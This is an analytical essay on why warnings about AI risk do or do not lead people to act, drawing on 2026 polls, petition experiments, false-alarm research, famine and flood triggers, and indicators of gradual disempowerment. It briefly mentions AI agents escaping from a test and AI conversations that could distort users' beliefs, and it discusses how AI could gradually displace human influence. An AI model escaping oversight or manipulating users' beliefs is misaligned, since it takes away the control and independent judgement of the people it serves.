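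The private precautions are mostly hard to see, so they are unlikely to spread in the way Wood and colleagues describe. Petitions and elections have public results, but a single signature or vote has almost no effect. The joint request to an employer and the local hearing are both reasonably effective and reasonably visible. But the request works only if colleagues cooperate, and they may be competing for the same jobs, while a hearing is possible only where someone plans to build a data centre.

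### When one person's contribution hardly counts

The earlier inequality for deciding whether to take a precaution works for a training course but breaks down for a law. Suppose again that a worker has a 10% chance of a $40,000 loss, and that a new law would halve the loss. The law is then worth $2,000 to her on average, the same as the course was. But she can simply enrol on the course, whereas the law depends on millions of other people. If an hour of campaigning has one chance in ten million of deciding whether the law passes:

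value of the hour to her = $2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.0002

That is a fiftieth of a cent, so nobody would campaign for this reason alone. But if 50 million workers face the same risk, the hour is worth $10,000 to them together. The figures are invented, but they show why self-interest is a poor explanation of political action. People who vote or sign petitions must have some other reason, such as concern for others, a sense of duty or the company of people who agree with them.

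Response efficacy also involves more beliefs. To think that signing a petition for a law would reduce the danger, a person has to believe that the law would work, that enough people acting together could get it passed, and that her own signature is worth adding. Standard questionnaires about precautions don't separate these beliefs, because they hardly differ for a radon test or an evacuation. Someone who says that nothing can be done about AI may doubt any of the three.

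The second belief is close to what psychologists call collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that it can achieve something by acting together. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined earlier studies and found that people were more likely to take collective action if they thought their group could succeed, identified with the group, and felt it had been treated unjustly. Group identity and a sense of injustice could both be harder to establish for AI risks. Steelworkers who lose their jobs when a plant closes can easily see themselves as a group, but the people who might lose influence to AI include almost everyone and have no name for themselves.

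Seeing others act doesn't always encourage political action. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) told some Hong Kong students how many fellow students planned to join a march. Those who learned that more students planned to march than they had expected became less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. Wood and colleagues found the opposite for household precautions, where each family needs its own emergency supplies even if its neighbours have theirs.

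Campaigners could test which effect is stronger for AI by sending each supporter one of three messages and counting how many people write to their representatives after each. The first would say that a proposed law would work, the second that thousands of people have already written about it, and the third only that the risk is serious. If response efficacy matters as much in politics as it does in health, the first message should lead clearly more people to write than the third. The second might do best if people want to join a crowd, or worst if they want to be needed.

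### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Four national polls from September and October 2026 found that Americans were worried about AI and favoured government action. Quinnipiac University released its poll of adults on 30 September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on the poll that the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, released on 8 October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the main finding of a Reuters/Ipsos poll of voters, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the network's own poll.

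| Poll | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | Effect of AI in "day-to-day lives" | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
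| AP-NORC | Speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC | Government ensuring that AI "stays under human control" | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether the Trump administration and Congress take AI risks "seriously enough" | Most voters said no and wanted new regulations |
| CBS News | What should happen to AI development | Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it |

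How cautious the public seems depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Together, 77% favoured slower development, compared with the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. The second option includes a reason for the pause and an end to it, which probably makes it easier to accept.

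Quinnipiac University describes the split between harm and good in answers about daily life as "little changed" between March and September, although the Hugging Face incident happened in between. This fits the earlier argument that a sudden incident is weak evidence of a slow harm, but it is a poor test of that argument because people horrified by the incident could reasonably think it had no bearing on their daily lives.

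The polls also give some evidence of whom people hold responsible. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to the government protecting workers, roughly the same share as for human control. Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought one party would handle it better than the other. Many people apparently want the government to act but don't know which politicians would.

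This could easily lower their sense of efficacy. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night, taking jobs including his own. He has personalised the risk, but he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One driver's remark can't show how common the feeling is, and none of the figures above measure it. To predict action, pollsters would do better to ask people whether they think they could make a difference than to ask how worried they are.

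Concern about an issue also doesn't make it a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among the 13 issues that voters said they cared about. The poll was for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, who had run for Congress against opposition from the AI industry, so its sponsor had no reason to want AI to come last.

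### From opinion to signature

The largest study to compare opinions about AI with political behaviour is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents could choose one of three petitions about AI and automation, or none. Those who chose one could follow a link at the end of the survey to sign it on Change.org.

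In the group that saw no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, which takes a minute or two, but only about 3% signed.

The gap is partly due to the survey's design. The researchers wanted to show the link as soon as people had chosen a petition, but the polling company didn't allow it, so respondents had to answer more questions first. Signing also meant leaving an anonymous survey for a public website. But these obstacles are small compared with those to most political action, so a poll in which 86% support safety standards is a very poor guide to how many people will do anything to get them.

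Battiston and colleagues also wanted to know why AI had not divided voters as other economic shocks have. They showed randomly selected respondents a statement by a fictitious politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote AI, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two.

| Statement | Share who wanted politicians to intervene | Share willing to sign any petition |
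|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements tended to weaken people's existing opinions, which is unusual for a political subject. Optimists who heard the case for worry became more worried, and pessimists who heard the case for optimism became less worried. The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures on the website, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party has little to gain from an extreme position on AI, especially while nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be. They see a risk that voters who want action and get none will lose interest in politics.

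This is a plausible explanation of why parties kept quiet, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim, that politicising AI reduces people's potential to mobilise. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but only slightly. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, increased demand for government action and had no clear effect on signing. A possible reason is that the politician promised to deal with the problem, so listeners felt they didn't need to. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a politician who describes the same threat but asks for help instead. If the explanation is right, more people should sign.

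When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies people supported. About half of them had become politically active on the subject or expected to, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues, which disaster researchers would recognise as milling.

The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues infer that people answered more out of concern for society than for themselves. They contrast this with an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of AI performing the task they did most often. The videos changed support for automation taxes and regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Personalising a warning may therefore affect which policies people want, even if people can want a policy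 without feeling personally threatened.

American opinion may have become more partisan since 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, but majorities of both parties supported protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

### Votes, data centres and a lawsuit

Two years after that survey, American politicians were no longer avoiding the subject. In the campaign for the November 2026 midterms, candidates in both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

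Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds little sign that AI swung votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a vote on AI. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, and groups that favour stricter safety rules did well. According to Transformer, a strong federal law is now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

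AI probably mattered most in local contests because voters there had something specific to decide. A data centre has an address, a developer and often a hearing date, so it resembles the hazards that warning researchers know best. Opponents can see one another at the hearing, and a few hundred people may be enough to change the outcome, which makes response efficacy and collective efficacy much higher than in a national debate about AI. If this explanation is right, people who worry equally about AI should be much more politically active where a data centre is planned than elsewhere.

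Some organisations have gone to court instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the case rests on California's laws against unfair business practices. The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger, and those warnings have apparently persuaded some listeners to act against the companies.

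A lawsuit avoids the problem that each person's contribution is tiny, because a few lawyers can bring one on behalf of everyone. For the same reason, it is poor evidence of how the public responds to warnings. The nonprofits were already organised and paid to act, and most of the people who share their worries took no part in the case.

### How much of this addresses gradual risks

Most of this action concerns sudden catastrophes or the local side effects of AI. Independent safety standards might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a safe and reliable model could replace a profession's beginners more quickly than an unreliable one. If the lawsuit succeeded, it would slow development and give people and institutions more time to adapt to gradual risks, though firms could still replace people with existing models.

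Support for protecting workers is the closest to a response to a slow-onset risk. Whether such protection would help with gradual disempowerment depends on its form. Keeping people in jobs that firms and governments need them to do would preserve some of their influence, but compensating them for lost wages would not. The polls don't distinguish between these two forms, and in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, hearing about the threat to jobs did not lead people to clearly favor one kind of policy.

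Support for keeping AI "under human control" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who has just read about AI agents escaping from a test will probably take the phrase to mean that engineers should be able to switch a system off. It could also mean that people should keep making the decisions in companies, courts and ministries. A pollster could ask half of a sample about each meaning. Support for government action will probably be lower for the second, because few people have pictured losing that role. If support is equally high for both, the public is readier to hear about gradual disempowerment than the research on personalisation suggests.

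The local contests over data centres may be more relevant to slow-onset AI risks than they seem. Residents who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills are using a kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, even though these residents aren't trying to prevent gradual disempowerment. For now, AI companies need land, power and permission from the people who live nearby. Those people can refuse, although the developer may then build in the next county.

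## Repeated warnings and agreed thresholds for action

People who warn about lost skills or lost influence may have to repeat themselves for years with no event to point to, unlike residents who oppose a data centre, who know when the hearing is and soon learn the result. Listeners may stop paying attention. Emergency officials have long worried that repeated hurricane and tornado warnings have this effect. One proposed remedy is a trigger, a measured threshold at which people have agreed in advance to take a specified action, so that the response doesn't depend on how alarmed they feel that year.

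### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

*Cry Wolf* (1984) describes the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's laboratory experiments on false alarms. Volunteers received a series of warnings before an expected electric shock. If the experimenter cancelled the threat, the next one frightened them less. In one experiment, they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did acted as soon as the first of three warnings began. Breznitz studied fear and protective behaviour separately, which matters because a person can be calmer about a second warning and still obey it.

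Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter did with residents of two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. Of those residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the false alarm for Bertha may still have kept some people at home. But few of those who planned to stay for the next hurricane gave false alarms as their reason. The largest group thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else.

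Only 6 to 8% of residents in the study named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18% for the Weather Channel. Dow concludes that officials had lost credibility, though she had no survey from before Bertha to show when the distrust began. People seem to have kept evacuating for dangerous storms while relying less on officials to identify them.

Tornado research gives more cause for concern. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in the early 2010s were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths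 by 12% to 29%. This suggests that people had stopped taking shelter, but the study did not observe what anyone did after a warning.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by asking people within a month of a tornado warning how they had responded. With other factors held constant, if a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Most areas had ratios above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10. These ratings did not predict whether they took protective action.

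Later surveys add complications. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a survey of residents of the southeastern United States, and *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports answers from 997 people in Kyushu, Japan.

| Study | Effect of more false alarms | Effect of believing there are more |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
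| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear effect on protective action | More protective action |
| *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* | No link with what people believed | Less evacuation |

It is unclear how a false-alarm ratio could change the behaviour of people who don't know it. They may learn from experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms. Trainor and colleagues also had low response rates and urge caution about their result. Together, the studies make a false-alarm effect plausible for tornadoes, but they don't establish its size or whether it holds for other hazards.

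People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described an event that hadn't happened as predicted, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. A failed forecast about AI could easily divide people in the same way, especially if it came from a company with a product to sell.

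False alarms may also delay people without making them ignore a warning. In the town of Carnation, where a siren had gone off by mistake many times, a resident told Nautilus that if she heard it again she would panic but wait to find out whether the danger was real. The false alarms had added to her milling time, one of the terms in the earlier inequality for evacuations.

### Repetition without a false alarm

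People can tire even of accurate warnings. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used records from 580,000 phones to track how people responded to alerts during the deadly wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. After the first evacuation alert, the number of phones connected to masts in the warned areas fell by about 80% within an hour and a half. The first alert of the next day had no visible effect overall, although people in high-income areas responded to that day's alerts.

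Alert fatigue is one explanation. Another is that many people who were willing and able to leave had already left. Phones can also disconnect because a fire has cut the power. The study therefore shows that later alerts achieved less, but it does not show that people had become indifferent to them.

Warnings about AI often repeat the same general message, so fatigue is a reasonable prediction. To test this, researchers could send one group the same warning about lost skills every month for a year, and another group a monthly warning that includes a new measurement each time. If repetition causes fatigue, the first group should open fewer messages over time, and the second group's interest should decline less. If both groups lose interest equally quickly, new evidence is a weaker remedy than it seems.

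Experts can also limit the damage from alarms that really were false. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open about them, which can reduce scepticism and increase trust. In the Kyushu survey, false alarms often left people pleased and at ease, and those who felt this way were less put off by frequent false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which players decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did little to increase compliance, but players followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing.

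### False alarms and warnings that have not come due

A tornado warning has an area and an expiry time, so anyone can check later whether it was right. A warning that AI will gradually take away people's influence usually has neither. If nothing obvious has happened after five years, a sceptic may call it a false alarm, a supporter may say the harm is still to come, and neither can prove the other wrong.

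The Parkfield earthquake came eleven years after the forecast date, so the forecast failed even though the fault was as dangerous as the scientists had thought. A forecast about AI could fail in the same way if the harm is real but arrives ten years late.

How much a quiet period should reassure people depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being true. If it implies a 10% chance of a visible disaster every year, five quiet years are only 59% as likely if it is true as if it is false (0.9⁵ = 0.59), so her estimate should fall to about 37%. But if the warning implies that nothing will be visible for ten years, five quiet years are no evidence against it, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

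Warnings about slow-onset AI risks would be easier to check if they included smaller forecasts with dates. For example, a professional body could predict that by the end of 2028, fewer than half of trainee translators will pass a test that three-quarters passed in 2024, and say what result would make it withdraw the warning. The body would run a greater risk of being publicly wrong than with a vague warning, but a correct forecast would give people a reason to keep listening.

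A successful warning may also look like a false alarm. If employers respond by making trainees practise without AI, the test scores won't fall. Only a comparison with employers who ignored the warning could show that it was justified.

### When a small chance is enough

A warning can be justified even if the event will probably not happen. Forecasters use the cost-loss rule, which is the earlier inequality about the training course in a simpler form:

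act if *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Here *p* is the probability of the event, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would avoid. If acting costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 200, the threshold is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Suppose people act on 20 warnings, each about an event with a 5% probability. They spend 200 in total and avoid one loss of 200 on average, so they break even. On average, no event follows 19 of the 20 warnings, although all 20 were reasonable.

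The share of false alarms is lower if some warnings come with higher probabilities. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, show that if every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds 5%, about 47% of warnings will be false alarms. They also defend the boy in Aesop's fable, estimating that at modern prices the villagers lose $60 of working time by running to help, while a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

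The rule assumes that people act on every warning. Roulston and Smith also consider the case where people comply less as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn. The table applies this version to the same cost of 10 and loss of 200, again with every probability equally common.

| Probability at which forecasters warn | Share who comply | Average cost |
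|---|---|---|
| No warnings | None | 100 |
| 5% | 100% (no loss of trust) | 9.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 95.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 74.8 |
| 58% | 58% | 63.9 |
| 80% | 80% | 72.8 |

If false alarms destroy trust this quickly, forecasters do best to wait until they are 58% sure, even though action is worthwhile at 5%. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But nobody knows how quickly trust falls, and the studies of hurricanes and tornadoes suggest that it falls much more slowly than this. Roulston and Smith also find that raising the threshold helps little when the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. They prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let people with different costs make their own decisions.

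For AI, the rule suggests tying each warning to a particular action. A 10% chance that trainees will lose an important skill easily justifies an hour's practice a week, but it may not justify banning AI from the office, which would be a far greater sacrifice. Someone who rejects the ban can still accept the practice, so a warning that recommends only the ban misses a chance to get the practice adopted.

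The threshold for acting on a slow hazard can also rise over time. Suppose that acting now would avoid a loss of 200, but that in ten years most of the damage will be permanent and the same action would avoid a loss of only 50. The probability needed to justify acting rises from 5% to 20%. If the probability of the hazard is 10% throughout, acting is worthwhile today but not in ten years. People who keep waiting for better evidence can therefore reach a point where doing nothing is sensible, even though they never found the warning to be wrong.

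### How attention to a problem fades

Public attention can fade even without false alarms. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern that he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts worry about a problem but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they are confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to a new problem. After that, the original issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

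Downs thought the cycle most likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many other people, and aren't exciting in themselves. The decline in hiring of young people fits this description well, since most workers have kept their jobs and many people benefit from cheap AI.

Attention to AI warnings has only partly followed the cycle. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The one-sentence statement about extinction followed in May, and in November governments met in Britain to discuss AI safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts put much more emphasis on investment. This looks like the decline that Downs described. But the Hugging Face incident and the midterm campaign brought AI back to prominence in 2026, and public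 concern had risen in the meantime, according to the polls discussed earlier.

One reason for the difference may be that AI keeps changing. Each new model or incident gives journalists something to report, whereas air pollution changed little between 1971 and 1972. This mainly helps sudden risks stay in the news, because a slight yearly fall in the number of trainees who can work without AI gives journalists no event to report. If Downs's account applies, coverage of slow-onset AI risks should fall faster after the midterms than coverage of AI incidents, and it should fall most where politicians start to discuss what protection would cost. Researchers could test this by counting stories about each.

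Downs argued that institutions governments create while the public is paying attention often survive after interest falls. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, was set up in 2023 and still tests models under the name AI Security Institute. The same reasoning favours agreeing on triggers while public interest is high, so that they can still work in years when few people are thinking about the problem.

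### Famine warnings and late responses

Famine is the slow-onset hazard for which international agencies have the most experience with thresholds. Under a scale that United Nations agencies and charities share, an area is in famine if all three of these conditions hold:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

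In an area of a million people, the last condition means 200 deaths a day. The scale makes famines easier to identify and compare, but it measures harm that has already happened. It can also miss slower disasters. Some famine researchers ask why a crisis that kills 4,000 people in three months should count as a famine when one that kills 100,000 over a year may not.

The 2011 famine in Somalia shows what can happen when governments wait for such a threshold. Forecasters began warning of a severe food crisis in August 2010 and repeated their warnings for about eleven months. Donors greatly increased their funding only around 20 July 2011, when the United Nations declared a famine in parts of the country. About a quarter of a million people died in the crisis, roughly half of them young children.

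The forecasts were good, so better forecasting alone would not have solved the problem. Many aid workers were in Nairobi for safety and had trouble distinguishing this crisis from Somalia's regular food shortages. Donors also feared that aid would reach an armed group that controlled much of the south. A declaration of famine creates no legal duty to send help, but some countries and organisations can't release emergency money until somebody has declared an emergency.

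A warning about AI could fail in the same way. Young people have always had some trouble finding a first job, just as Somalia had often had food shortages, so officials may not recognise an unusually bad year. If they wait to act until a profession has run out of experienced people, they will have strong evidence of the problem but few ways to fix it.

### Money that a forecast releases

Some agencies now act on a forecast instead of waiting for the harm. Before the 2020 monsoon, the United Nations emergency fund set aside money for Bangladesh and agreed which river forecast would trigger its release. The forecast came in July, and families received about $53 each around the time the flood peaked. Pople, Hill and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) that families that received the money were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating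 during the flood and were still eating better three months later.

The study compared families who received the cash with similar families the scheme had not managed to pay, rather than with a randomly chosen group. This is good evidence that early cash helps, but weaker evidence that automatic triggers are better than quick decisions by officials. The trigger's main advantage is that nobody had to persuade others to release money while the river was rising.

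A trigger can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Malawi bought drought insurance from an African Union agency, and after a terrible harvest in 2016 the agency's model calculated that the country was owed nothing. The model was based on a slower-growing maize than most farmers had planted. The agency corrected the error and paid about $8 million, but the money arrived months after people needed it. Anyone who designs a trigger for AI harms should expect mistakes like this and decide in advance who can override the trigger's result.

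### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have their own thresholds, mostly for dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document about its newest model, dated a day earlier, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is going.

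Anthropic's use of a forecast improves on the famine scale in one respect. The company did not wait until the acceleration was beyond doubt to say that the threshold applied.

Outsiders have more trouble checking the decision. METR, which ran the trial with software developers, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* five days before the announcement. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding to a general audience. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

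That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word. An earlier review shows why independent access matters. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report drew on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

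The consequences of crossing the threshold are also much less automatic than in Bangladesh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will admit outside evaluators but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. This reluctance is understandable, since a company that slowed down alone might lose customers to its rivals. But it means the announcement is mainly a warning, and other people have to decide how to respond.

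### What incident laws count

California and New York instead use safety incidents as the trigger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

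These laws should help the authorities learn about dangerous failures, but they aren't designed for gradual harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment doesn't happen in a single incident, so if AI replaced beginners in every law firm in California over ten years, no developer would have to report it.

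Laws about mass layoffs come closer. In March 2025, New York began asking employers who file a layoff notice whether automation was a reason. But employers may prefer not to say so, and the research on young workers suggests that the main change is in hiring, where firms don't have to file a notice when they decide not to advertise a job.

Anthropic's threshold also does not measure gradual social harm. Faster research could bring such harm sooner, but AI could improve quickly while institutions adopt it slowly, or institutions could become dependent on a model that has stopped improving.

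### Measuring a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things researchers could measure to detect gradual disempowerment. The table lists some of them, along with two others that researchers already measure. The problems in the last column are judgements.

| Possible indicator | What it might reveal | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income that goes to AI instead of workers | Less need for people's work | Company accounts don't separate AI from other capital |
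| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Less human control of firms | A manager may approve every decision without reading it |
| Share of popular culture that AI produces | Less human influence on culture | Much work is a mixture |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws that people can no longer follow | Laws were complex long before AI |
| Young people's employment in exposed occupations | Fewer ways into a profession | AI is only one possible cause |
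| Rate of AI conversations that could distort a user's beliefs | Less independent judgement | Only the AI company has the data |

None of these indicators measures influence directly, and each could also rise for a harmless reason. For example, a firm might let AI make thousands of minor decisions to give its managers more time for important ones. Several indicators moving together would be better evidence than any one of them, provided they didn't all move because of a shared cause such as a recession.

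Direct tests may be more informative. Once a year, a hospital or tax office could try to run a department for a day without AI and record the share of the day's work that got done. A falling share would mean that the institution was becoming less able to reverse its decision to use AI. The test wouldn't measure whether the institution still served the public, but managers could understand the result and act on it.

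The baseline for a threshold also needs care, because a long-lasting harm can raise it. In the United States, one slow social harm already has an automatic trigger. When unemployment is high, states pay unemployment benefits for longer. Under the basic rule, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must be at least 5% and at least 20% higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years. After 2008, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years, and states risked losing the extra benefits even though jobs were still scarce. Congress had to let them compare with an earlier year.

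This is another shifting baseline, this time set by law. A trigger for young people's jobs should therefore use a fixed comparison, such as the gap since November 2022 between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The American figures would already have set off a trigger with a 10% threshold, but not one with a 25% threshold.

### Who would have to act

Even a good indicator achieves nothing unless somebody is required to respond to it. For young people's jobs, this is easy to arrange. A legislature could decide now that if the gap stayed above 25% for a year, the labour ministry would pay employers to train beginners, with money already budgeted. The scheme might be wasteful if AI were not the cause, but beginners would still receive training, so the mistake would cost less than a mistaken ban on AI. The cost-loss rule favours precautions like this, which are useful even after a false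 alarm.

With gradual disempowerment, it is harder to find anyone whom an agreed threshold could bind. The government would be the obvious choice, but if it no longer needed people's taxes or labour, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it would have less reason to keep a promise to protect people's influence. Companies that profited from the change would have a reason to lobby for a higher threshold each time the indicator approached it.

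Legislators could make a trigger harder to weaken by requiring an independent statistics office to measure the indicator and publish the result on a fixed date, and by allowing citizens to sue if the government fails to act. Courts can enforce a duty even when the public has lost interest. But these protections depend on judges, officials and voters who still have some power over the government, so they would be much easier to establish before the indicator has moved far.
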